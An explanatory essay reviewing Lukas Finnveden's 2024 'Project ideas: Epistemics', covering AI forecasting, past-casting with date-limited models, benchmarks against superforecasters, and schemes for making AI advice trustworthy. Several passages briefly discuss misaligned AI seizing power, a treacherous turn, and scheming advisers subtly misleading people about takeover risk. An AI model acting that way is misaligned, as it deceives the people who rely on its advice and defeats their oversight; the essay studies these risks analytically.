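# Lukas Finnveden's "Project ideas: Epistemics" (2024): its argument, its proposals and what has come of them

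## What the post is, why it urges early action, and how readers received it

In the first days of January 2024, Lukas Finnveden published "Project ideas: Epistemics", a list of work that could make advanced AI good for epistemics instead of bad. People who write about the long-run effects of AI use "epistemics" to mean how people and institutions form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Finnveden posted the list on his blog and on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites used by many people who worry about AI risk. He was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and before that a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought's short biography, *Lukas Finnveden*.

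The list belongs to a series about transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate most economically relevant work, with correspondingly large effects on society. Finnveden (2024) introduced the series in *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well*. To be included, a project had to be especially valuable if transformative AI arrives within ten years or so, and its main aim could not be to control AI or to align it with human intentions. A footnote also excludes projects that are mainly about engineered pandemics. Most of the projects would be worth doing even if everyone knew that AI would turn out aligned. Besides epistemics, the series covers governance during explosive growth, the possible sentience and rights of digital minds, backup plans for misaligned AI, and AI that cooperates well. Finnveden writes that few of the ideas are his own, and in the epistemics post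 he especially thanks Carl Shulman, a researcher with whom he had written about AI and lock-in in 2022.

Finnveden sorts the epistemics projects into three groups. The first is technical and applies differential technology development, which means speeding up protective or useful technologies relative to dangerous ones. Here, the technology to speed up is AI's ability to find correct answers to important questions. The second group aims to get people to use such AI and trust it as much as it deserves. The third is legislation against bad persuasion, mainly limits on using language models to persuade people.

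He also names two favourites in the abstract of Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), the copy on that research organisation's website. One is to start an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions, and the other is to develop and advocate for the anti-persuasion laws. Neither comes from the technical group, which is a little surprising, since he gives that group a lot of space and thinks trustworthy AI depends heavily on it.

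### How AI could improve or damage people's beliefs

Finnveden's first reason for hope is that people could become far more confident that an AI system is motivated to find and report the truth than they can be about a typical human. He thinks this would make it safer to hand over hard investigations to AI. In some cases, such confidence will require significant progress on alignment, a major condition that he mentions only in brackets.

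Society has some ability to agree on the answer to a question once the evidence is overwhelming, but gathering that much evidence takes a great deal of skilled work. If AI also makes this work cheap, people could have overwhelming evidence on much harder topics.

Finnveden's remaining hope is based on experiments. Developers can control what data a model has seen, whereas human experts can't forget the last five years. Researchers could vary the architecture, the training or the way several AIs interact, and see which version correctly answers questions it hasn't seen the answers to. He gives the example of AI systems predicting the events of 2030 from data that stop in 2020. Researchers could then apply the methods that pass to questions whose answers are harder to check.

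Finnveden uses these experiments to support the other two hopes. He argues that if a system keeps getting unseen questions right, that is evidence that it reports honestly and that its investigations lead towards the truth. This seems correct for questions whose answers somebody can eventually look up, but weaker for others. A system could slant its answers when it doesn't expect anyone to score them, so a good record on election forecasts is weak evidence about its answers on ethics. Finnveden grants that areas without ground truth (a known right answer to compare with) are more difficult. He is optimistic that strategies which work on checkable questions will carry over, and he sketches how that might happen, but he has no results to show that they do.

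The first danger Finnveden lists is persuasion. He expects AI to become significantly better at it than humans, partly because a widely deployed system could learn from vastly more conversations than any person has ever had. People's beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what whoever controls the AI wants them to believe. He cites no experiments to support this forecast.

People will probably use AI assistants to select and filter what they read, and Finnveden sees a danger that this could lock in their existing views. Someone may ask an assistant to shield them from views that they find reprehensible but that are correct, and so never change their mind. Communities may press their members to adopt such a filter, whatever the stated purpose. But the same assistant could be crucial for defending a person against outside manipulation, so telling people to do without one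 is not a good solution.

Finnveden also worries that AI could weaken the incentive for accuracy. Until now, a group's influence has depended partly on having accurate beliefs about the world. If AI takes over all the decisions, people's own beliefs could get much worse without reducing their influence. He is unsure about this argument. He notes that religions have spread despite containing many false beliefs, in some cases giving a competitive advantage to the groups that adopted them. Still, he finds it hard to rule out that the pressure towards accuracy was important.

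### Why not leave it until later?

Finnveden wants good answers about how to treat digital minds, how nations could coordinate an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-feeding growth in AI capability), and what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap. He says one of the best arguments against working on these questions today is that future AI can help solve them. He replies that the help has to come before the decisions are made.

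Finnveden first discusses the decision of what to do about misaligned AI. He reasons that very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power violently, so most of the risk comes from people who mistakenly underestimate a real danger. He concludes that excellent, trusted analysis of how likely misalignment is would cut that risk significantly. This argument depends on the risk coming mostly from mistakes. A company or a government could judge the danger correctly and go ahead anyway, because it expects a rival to go ahead if it holds back. Better beliefs alone would not remove that incentive. Finnveden partly addresses this problem by adding that AI could help develop treaties and monitoring systems, but that benefit also depends on whether the parties sign.

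In the main text, Finnveden says only that it is unclear whether AI will, by default, be able to analyse these problems before or after it can cause them. He gives his reason for pessimism in a footnote: current AI methods benefit a lot from strong feedback, and it seems plausible to him that creating scary technologies offers better feedback than providing great policy analysis on how to handle them. One possible reason is that the makers of a new device soon find out whether it works, whereas a treaty can take ten years to fail and nobody ever sees what would have happened without it.

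Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* made the same point in April 2026. It argues that coding agents are so good partly because developers can easily check what works. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a conceptual clarification really clarifies something or is merely satisfying. This fits Finnveden's footnote but narrows its scope, because the paper counts forecasting among the applications that are relatively easy to score, and forecasts are a good part of what a policymaker would want from an adviser. The delay Finnveden fears should therefore be worst in philosophy and other conceptual work, and milder in forecasting.

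They also complicate the case for building tools early. As AI does more of the research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power could build strong epistemic tools quickly, and the hard part would be getting people to trust the right ones. If so, a tool built by hand in 2024 matters less for what it can do than for the trust and habits people have formed around it. The researchers still warn against waiting until such tools are trivially cheap, because the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot when progress is fast.

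One objection to consulting AI about the dangers of AI is that anyone who fears misalignment ought to distrust its advice. Finnveden concedes this in a footnote, but describes two situations in which people could trust an AI's advice and still worry about misalignment. Developers may have aligned systems at one capability level and still worry about more capable ones. Or people may be able to trust that an AI typically behaves well, or behaves well on questions they can spot-check, but still worry about a treacherous turn, in which a system that has seemed cooperative suddenly turns against its overseers.

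Such situations could arise, and the one with an aligned but weaker adviser helps his case most. Spot-checks help less, because nobody can spot-check the estimate he most wants, which is how likely the next model is to seize power. A misaligned adviser would also gain more from a false answer to that question than to almost any other. Forethought's researchers also worry that misaligned, power-seeking systems could mislead people wherever people can't check the answers, in ways designed to disempower them.

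### Choices that are hard to reverse

Finnveden's other reason for acting early is path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on early choices that are hard to undo. He describes three ways it could arise.

Finnveden argues that bad judgment might perpetuate itself. If the epistemic landscape gets bad enough, people may no longer have the good judgment to switch to something better, and if they can choose between methods, they may pick whichever one lets them keep their current views. He thinks this applies doubly to ethics and other parts of philosophy, where there is little objective standard. He has opinions about which processes of deliberation he would trust, but someone who had already gone down a bad path might not share them. This argument is coherent, but it is the least supported part of his case. He doesn't say how bad "bad enough" is, and he offers no example of a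 society that got stuck this way.

His point about reputation is more ordinary and easier to believe. Trust takes a long time to earn, so if people are to rely on an institution many years from now, it should start building its track record immediately. Whoever fills a niche first may also keep a semi-permanent advantage.

However, users may come to rely on an early tool that doesn't deserve their trust, a problem Forethought's researchers call trust lock-in. A mediocre tool could gather users before better ones exist, and commercial incentives could lead it to recommend itself over its rivals. Someone with an agenda could also present a manipulative tool as a neutral aid. The researchers do not conclude that careful people should hold back, because some tool will get the first-mover advantage in any case, and it might be bad if those who worry about misplaced trust leave that advantage to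 others. The reputation argument is therefore a reason to want trustworthy builders to hurry, but not builders in general.

Finnveden calls the third path dependence a veil of ignorance. The philosopher John Rawls used the phrase for a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. In Finnveden's version, people do not yet know which views AI-based methods will support in their disputes. Until they find out, it may be possible to convince them that certain methods are reliable and that everyone would gain from agreeing to give those methods significant weight. Once the methods have given answers, anyone whose existing opinion they contradict has an incentive to deny that they are reliable.

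Finnveden describes the incentive convincingly, but it is less clear that the agreement would hold. A group that endorsed a method in advance can withdraw its endorsement when the method goes against the group, and Finnveden claims only that having gone on the record "might increase their inclination" to trust later claims. By the time he wrote, some people may also have felt that they already knew which side AI was on, since, as he mentions in another footnote, some models will write a poem about Joe Biden but refuse to write one about Donald Trump. The argument works best for methods that nobody has yet tried on a controversial question, and fewer of those remain as more chatbots are released to the public.

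Finnveden makes this case tentatively. He returned to the subject in August 2024 with *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, a Forethought essay mostly about how to choose good interventions, and still called his account of why the work could be important a "basic impression".

### Reception

The post drew little discussion. On a mirror of the EA Forum, it has 43 karma (the forum's tally of readers' votes) and one comment, an automated summary. The introduction to the series has 66 karma and a comment from a reader, Alexandra Bos, who had added it to a list of lists of project ideas.

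Readers left a handful of short comments on LessWrong. One had just set up a challenge on Manifold, a prediction-market site, for bots that use language models to forecast events a month ahead. Another asked which of these tools the market would supply anyway. A third proposed a danger Finnveden had left out, which is that people attribute inner humanity to AIs that produce only its outward form.

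The bluntest objection came from a commenter on the Substack version of Finnveden's *Project ideas*, who wrote that neural networks cannot reason and never will. The commenter said that neural networks asked to resolve an incoherence invent new and crazier claims, which adds to their errors. People instead need an AI that can work out the truth when all the "reliable sources" are wrong, the commenter argued, and it would have to include symbolic and Bayesian methods. The commenter also admitted to having no idea what they were talking about. The prediction about neural networks now looks wrong. By 2026 Forethought's researchers no longer saw the quality of the underlying models as the central bottleneck, and thought that many useful epistemic tools could probably run on existing ones. But the point about unreliable sources is a good one. It is the ground-truth problem again, which Finnveden's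 experiments do not solve for questions where nobody can find out who was right.

A few months later, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, endorsed a similar idea more emphatically. In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, published on 19 May 2024, Todd (2024) recommended organisations that use AI to improve people's ability to know what is true and to make better decisions on that basis. He adds an argument that Finnveden's list lacks. If transformative AI might come soon, Todd suggests building something that gets more useful as AI gets more capable, so that your ability to help accelerates too. He came across the idea on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area that February and thanks Shulman, who first suggested it. Finnveden thanks Shulman too, so a common source is the most likely explanation for the resemblance.

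Shulman made the case himself on the 80,000 Hours podcast, emphasizing trust. He said that even if AI systems can make great advances, society may need a lot of work on its ability to test and verify claims of honest AI advice, and that the influence of such advice has to grow faster than AI disinformation and propaganda.

In March 2025, Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, held a hackathon on AI for epistemics. Austin (2025), in *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, reported about forty participants, nine judged projects and three winners, who split $10,000. One winning tool highlights passages in a LessWrong post that are disputed in the comments. Another looks for errors in published research serious enough to justify a retraction, and its builders ran it on a hundred papers rather than presenting one or two favorable cases. The third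 helps a user make a decision by laying out options and weighted factors in a table.

Finnveden attended the hackathon, and the organisers listed his August 2024 essay among their resources. This is some evidence that people in this small field read him, but not that the January list led to the event. Austin, one of the organisers, traces the hackathon to a conversation with Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit a couple of months earlier, and the participants' outline of project ideas came from three other people. Austin had hoped for more submissions and more people from outside the organisers' networks, and he saw no clear path from the prototypes to tools that people would use. Two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit. In his opening speech, Stuhlmüller had raised the harder problem of how to tell whether a tool improves people's thinking or is just a fun interface "with knobs to play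 with".

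## Speeding up the AI abilities that help people reach correct answers

Making AI better at hard questions might also make it more dangerous, so Finnveden distinguishes two ways of getting better answers from it. Developers can raise a model's latent capabilities, which are what it could do with the right prompting or training. They can also improve elicitation, which means getting a model to use abilities it already has for its users' purposes. Training a larger model mostly raises latent capabilities, while finding a prompt that gets better forecasts from an existing model is elicitation.

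Finnveden thinks the best technical projects are about elicitation, or getting models to use their latent capabilities. In his view, takeover risk comes largely from these capabilities, since a misaligned model could probably use them to seize power even if its developers had never managed to use them. Elicitation shows developers what their models can do, and therefore what risks they pose. It also lets developers use those abilities to supervise AI systems and get advice about takeover risk.

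In a footnote, Finnveden concedes that better elicitation could also speed up AI research, and so lead to models with greater latent capabilities. He accepts this risk because the effect is indirect. He also thinks developers can probably build dangerous models through fairly straightforward scaling and tinkering, so better reasoning won't bring those models much sooner. Still, he would rather aim the work at neglected abilities such as forecasting than at commercially attractive ones such as coding. This seems reasonable, though eliciting abilities is hard to separate from adding them in practice. Training a model on thousands of forecasting questions may bring out a skill it already had or give it a new one, and he later wrote that he expects such work to do some of both.

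### Understanding, building and work that lasts

In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden contrasts "understanding" the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) with "building" new technologies (coding, AI and biological research, and robotics). He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for understanding to get ahead of building, because new technologies could cause accidents or help the wrong people, and better understanding might reduce both risks.

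This advice is useful only if it is possible to speed up AI's ability to understand without also speeding up its ability to build. Besides the difference in feedback, Finnveden argues that building is better suited to precise mathematical models and easier to divide into specialised parts, while understanding more often requires combining messy information from many fields and correcting for political bias. He grants that there are exceptions, and forecasting may be a big one, since a system that predicts well which experiments will succeed would be as useful to an AI developer as to a policymaker.

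Finnveden also compares the knowledge developers can use for their own goals with the knowledge an AI could use for its goals. In his example, an AI trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only a list of projected prices. He therefore counts scalable oversight (methods, such as debate between AIs, that let people judge work they could not judge unaided) among the most useful projects for both epistemics and alignment.

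Finnveden expected much of the work that improves AI judgment in the short run to be irrelevant after a couple of years, so he proposed two tests for lasting work. First, a project should benefit from more computing power, because methods that exploit computation tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Second, industry should not be about to do the same work anyway with more money, as it is with general-purpose agents.

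Finnveden thought one project passed this test. In it, some AI systems would write forecasting questions about the next day's newspaper, others would answer them, and still others would read the paper when it came out and record what happened. Developers can then generate more questions by using more computing power.

The LessWrong reader who asked what the market would supply anyway had made a similar point. The reader noted that OpenAI's customers already value accuracy, and advised altruists to choose an approach where they could outperform the competition. This advice and Finnveden's second test are hard to apply because both require predicting what companies will do. Forecasting looked neglected to Finnveden in January 2024, but by 2026 it had attracted several startups.

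### Testing forecasters on the past

Finnveden hopes for experiments on unseen questions, and past-casting is a way to run them for forecasting. A researcher takes a model whose training data stop at a known date and collects questions about events after that date. The researcher sets some questions aside and uses the rest to try out different prompts, training methods and scaffolding (the program around a model that gives it tools and steps to follow). The researcher then tests the resulting versions on the questions set aside to see which forecasts best.

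The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model gives 90% to a ceasefire that happens, 30% to an interest-rate cut that doesn't, and 60% to a candidate who loses, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their squares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, which average to about 0.153. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

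Suppose the same model gives 70%, 20% and 40% with a different prompt. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16, which average about 0.097. The second prompt scores better, even though its ceasefire forecast was less confident, because squaring heavily penalizes the first prompt's miss on the election. In practice, three questions are too few for choosing a method.

How far AI can be trained to forecast depends on the time horizon. In the Forethought essay, Finnveden expects plenty of data for forecasts of the next day or so, and enough for forecasts of one to twelve months to show which kinds of reasoning do well. Beyond a year there are no results to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves, using what they learned from the medium-range questions. He wants those lessons in a form people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, rather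 than a 100,000-word prompt that gets good results for no known reason. He also proposes having a red team make the AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible. If people who used that advice made terrible forecasts without noticing, he would assume that a scheming AI could mislead them too.

All of this depends on the model not already having the answers. They can leak through search, because a newspaper may update an old article after the event. According to Finnveden, researchers who built a forecasting system in 2024 solved this by allowing only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web.

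The other leak is through training data. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model Kodak's name, its stock ticker and the date 29 July 2020, but no news, and asked whether the stock rose or fell. The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to a rise. Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan the day before, and its stock traded up by roughly 318%. Across their sample, this kind of recall dropped almost to zero for dates after the training data ended. Before that point, the model's readings of news headlines predicted returns better where its recall was stronger, which suggests that some of its apparent forecasting ability came from memory.

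### Models trained only on old text

Finnveden's more ambitious proposal in January 2024 was to train models on data in chronological order. Each new batch of text would then be later than anything the model had seen, and developers could insert explicit forecasting questions during training and score the answers. By August he was asking whether this order would damage a model's abilities, and what to do when developers want to go through the data more than once. He wanted small trials early, because a company has to commit to the order before an expensive training run begins.

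In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They trained twelve models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (fragments of words). The researchers kept only pages that a web crawler had already collected by the cutoff. This rule may date a page from the 1990s to 2015, but as Finnveden had pointed out, that error is harmless, because it excludes some old text without letting in any from after the cutoff.

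They then asked the models whether 61,290 news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's stock. When each headline was rated by a model from the year before the headline appeared, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, with hindsight, the return was 33.0 basis points higher. The researchers also isolated the part of the 2024 model's ratings that differed from the earlier models' ratings. A one-standard-deviation rise in that part was associated with an extra 26.4 basis points, which they used as their measure of the premium from leaked hindsight.

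Hindsight improved the model's overall performance by 4.7 basis points, or about a sixth, so the 26.4 does not mean that hindsight nearly doubled performance. An improvement of a sixth is still enough to mislead an investor, and leakage could be larger for questions with more memorable answers.

But the models are too weak for most of what Finnveden wanted. They score about 23% on a standard four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, no better than guessing. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in a series of dated models going back to 1999. An automatic judge preferred these models' answers in only 13% to 17% of comparisons with a model of similar size trained on 31 times as much text. To check for leaks, the researchers asked each model to continue a list of US presidents, and none could name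 a president elected after its cutoff.

Gao and colleagues mention a larger model, with 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of dated text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's *Introducing talkie* (2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931. That text comes to 260 billion tokens, according to Willison (2026) in a piece also titled *Introducing talkie*. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes *TypewriterLM*, which has 7.24 billion parameters and an even earlier cutoff. Finnveden had expected that experiments reaching back more than a century would need mostly synthetic text, which could introduce knowledge of the present. Old books and newspapers have turned out to supply more of the training text than he expected.

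Talkie's makers measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to a model of this kind. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their report that surprise rises after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This is a promising start on long-range past-casting. The next step would be to get probabilities from such a model and see which ways of reasoning improve them.

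### How good AI forecasters are

Forecasters have made much faster progress with ordinary models and live questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

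Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasting, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. The Institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat, and planned a new round for fall 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gets new human forecasts for each tournament, so this objection does not apply to its results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would trail by 20 points if they gave about a 41% chance to something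 that happened and the professionals gave it 50%, while a gap of 0.26 points is too small to notice. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year before his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August 2026, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition.

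A harder objection is that AI forecasters may be relying on other people's forecasts. For market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the market's price ten days before their forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting that price unchanged.

| Forecaster on market questions | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
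| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best entry | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price if you test only those two. Dominus thinks testing only those two is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reason is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which got attention because it led the same leaderboard.

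The human forecasters saw the market prices too, so none of this refutes parity. But the reliance on prices matters more for Finnveden's purposes, since few of the questions he wants answered have a market. ForecastBench's own models did little better than a coin flip without one, though they also lacked the search tools and scaffolding of the best entries. AI did better on questions that ForecastBench generates from economic, conflict and other data series, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Looking up base rates helps on these questions, and AI is well suited to that. So AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions with good data or an active market, and the evidence is thinner for other questions.

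### Forecasts that depend on a choice

The January post called conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if some other event occurs, even more helpful than other forecasts when people can affect that event. For example, a government considering a treaty wants to know what will happen if it signs and if it doesn't.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

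Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action causes. In Alexander's example, the economy might be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because a bad economy helped them win. One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI.

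The Institute is testing such methods in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. It's a clever test, but the save file contains everything that could matter, and much of the difficulty in politics is knowing which variables to include.

Forecasts about AI have an especially poor record. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of mathematics' most famous open questions) that year, and it solved one. This is a serious problem for Finnveden's project, because he mainly wants advice on how to handle AI.

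### Philosophy and aids to reasoning

Finnveden includes philosophy, even though its answers can't be scored against outcomes, because good decisions also depend on what ought to happen. Another reason is that some of the questions he raises may be urgent, such as when people should stop deliberating and lock in their views. He suggests that lessons from using Tom Davidson's method for detecting misleading arguments on checkable questions could carry over to philosophy.

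He also lists tools for helping people reason. An AI could pass an ideological Turing test, which means arguing for an ideology well enough to convince its adherents that it is one of them. It could then tell you how they would respond to an argument. It could also search your stated views for contradictions, or notice when a common bias might be affecting your reasoning and give you a counterexample.

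Finnveden says ideally someone would test whether these tools help people answer difficult questions, but he cites no trial. He notes in the August essay that such trials take longer than trials of AI forecasters, because participants have to forecast real future events and wait for the outcomes.

A tool could fail such a trial even if it works as designed. In another footnote, Finnveden credits Fin Moorhouse with the worry that a tool for finding contradictions could make a mistaken worldview more extreme. Someone who firmly believes one conspiracy theory may need to adopt several more to make it consistent with everything else they know. The tool shows that beliefs conflict but not which one is wrong, and people will tend to give up the one they hold less strongly.

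### Did forecasting need the help?

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who said his AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Success like this supports Finnveden's belief that developers could get good forecasts out of language models by testing and refining their methods. It also suggests that general forecasting no longer meets his criterion that a project be something industry won't do anyway.

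It may still have passed the test in January 2024. According to the Forethought essay, Open Philanthropy, where Finnveden worked, paid the startup FutureSearch to develop forecasting evaluations. FutureSearch is now one of the companies claiming to beat the stock market, so philanthropic money may have helped start the business that now makes further philanthropic funding unnecessary. It is hard to say whether that business would have come just as soon without the money.

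His warning about short-lived improvements also looks right. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a better scaffold built by hand will probably give only a brief advantage. Scaffolding has still become more valuable. The best bot using a single standard prompt came second of 96 in a Metaculus tournament in 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

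Traders also want different things from forecasts than Finnveden does. They profit from knowing something before other people do, so they have reason to keep a good forecast private. They also don't need to know whether a policy causes an outcome if predicting the outcome is enough to make money. A philanthropist who accepts the August test results would now do better to fund public trials of conditional forecasts, causal forecasts and forecasts about AI than to fund another general forecasting bot.

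## Making AI advice trustworthy to outsiders and getting it used

Even if an AI gives excellent advice, most people have no way of knowing that it does. The second group of projects in Finnveden's list addresses this problem.

### Justifications that readers can check

One approach is for a model to attach a long justification to each answer. Ideally, Finnveden writes, a reader could check each step separately, and the conclusion would follow if every step were correct. He adds that this may not be feasible.

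A reader who can check an argument this way doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. The reasoning a model writes down may not match the computation that produced the answer, and it may have been written for a bad purpose. Neither matters much if the argument is solid, just as a proof with no gaps is valid even if a known liar wrote it.

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A computer program confirmed that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the agents. People still have to read the theorem itself, because the program can't check whether it is the one they wanted. This theorem shows that speeds can become infinite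 when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is different from showing that they can without one.

Suppose a government asks an AI whether to sign a treaty limiting the computing power used for training. The answer might depend on whether rivals would comply, whether inspectors would notice cheating, and how much the limits would cost. Each is a judgment from incomplete evidence, and small doubts add up. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. An adviser could also mislead the government using only true statements, by leaving out the evidence on the other side, and checking each step wouldn't reveal the omission.

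A second AI assigned to find omissions might catch what the first one leaves out. This is one reason to use debate and other forms of scalable oversight, but Finnveden suspects that getting them to work on controversial topics may be a different task from getting them to work on technical ones. He therefore wants researchers to test them specifically on controversial questions.

### Disclosure, and who could verify it

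A company could instead describe how it trained a model, so that outsiders can look for possible sources of bias. Releasing all the training data is unattractive because the data are valuable and there is too much to check easily. Finnveden thinks Constitutional AI helps with both problems. In this method, developed by Anthropic, a model critiques and ranks answers using a short list of written principles, so the company can publish the principles instead of the many examples generated from them. For text from the internet, the company could describe how it collected and filtered the pages.

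Outsiders may not believe the company, so Finnveden also proposes whistleblower policies and third-party auditors. For high-stakes cases, such as those between countries, he suggests adding technical checks on how developers use their computing power.

Published principles show what a company intended, which may differ from what the model learned. They also go out of date. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings Institution, describes how a user asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok in July 2025 to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologized for the "idiotic response", and the version he released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". An audit completed a week earlier would not have covered that version. Disclosure is therefore useful only if it continues for as long as the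 company can change the model.

How much anyone can verify depends on their skills and resources. A busy citizen can't judge a training method and has to rely on track records and endorsements from people they already trust. An auditor with access to the company could compare the company's public account with its internal records and run independent tests. A rival state with its own AI developers could repeat the main experiments, or even an entire training run. Finnveden proposes working out which abilities government auditors, opposition parties and foreign allies would need, and urging them to develop those abilities.

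His August essay for Forethought suggests helping the busy citizen by having institutions with different political affiliations all check the same system, so that most people would trust at least one of the institutions. Alternatively, each institution could train its own truth-seeking AI, and they could see whether the answers converge.

Agreement between AI systems from opposing political camps is good evidence only if the systems are independent. Truth Social, a conservative social network, has a chatbot called Truth Search that cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets when Brookings tested it. It still came out left of centre on two political quizzes, like most mainstream chatbots. But Truth Search relies on Perplexity, a general AI search engine, so its agreement with the mainstream is weak evidence that the mainstream is right.

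### Asking people what would convince them

Finnveden says that putting a trust scheme into practice is by far the best way to test it. Researchers could then see whether people trust the organisation more and whether the scheme stops it from misleading them. The second check is essential because a scheme could reassure people without constraining the organisation.

He suggests a survey as a quicker option. It would give officials, AI researchers, Democrats and Republicans some plausible stories about the future and ask which AI systems they would trust and why. If people turn out to trust AI too much, the right project is to spell out reasons for scepticism. He warns that people will find it hard to predict their reactions from a rough description, especially since those reactions will partly depend on everyone else's.

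Surveys of actual users avoid some of this problem. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the UK general election of July 2024. As many as 13% had used chatbots for political information relevant to their vote. Of those who used chatbots for politics, 87% considered them accurate and 62% politically neutral.

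caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of US voters expected to use chatbots for information about the midterms. Most voters distrust AI, but the groups that use it most trust it more than others do. A campaign to raise trust could therefore make existing users too credulous, and a campaign for scepticism would repeat what non-users already think. These results don't show what evidence would change anyone's mind, which is what Finnveden most wanted to learn.

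### Organisations and tools

One of Finnveden's two favourite projects is an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions. Its model is GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities. He says many people trust GiveWell because it explains its research thoroughly enough for others to criticise and spot-check it. An organisation with the best AI could do similar research on many more topics.

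The analogy is weakest on scale. GiveWell's critics can concentrate on a short list of recommendations, but if an organisation publishes thousands of AI-written reviews, most of them may never get a serious outside reader, however clearly it lays out the evidence. It could pay critics to attack a random sample, but it would then spend a good part of its savings on checking.

Finnveden's model for a government source of AI advice is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress set up in the 1970s as a non-partisan source of information. Before then, Congress had relied more on the Office of Management and Budget, whose director the president appoints. A similar agency for AI advice would make the government less dependent on companies' AI advisers and keep the advice from becoming a tool of the executive branch. As evidence that the CBO has worked, Finnveden cites a survey in which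 more than 30 economists agreed that its forecasts for both parties' bills had been credible, and none disagreed.

That's impressive, but other people's trust is harder to win than economists'. Much of the CBO's work is also estimating costs, which people can later compare with real budgets. An AI agency would face questions that no later figure will settle, such as how to treat digital minds, and the parties may disagree about the values involved. Congress could also cut the agency's budget after an unwelcome answer.

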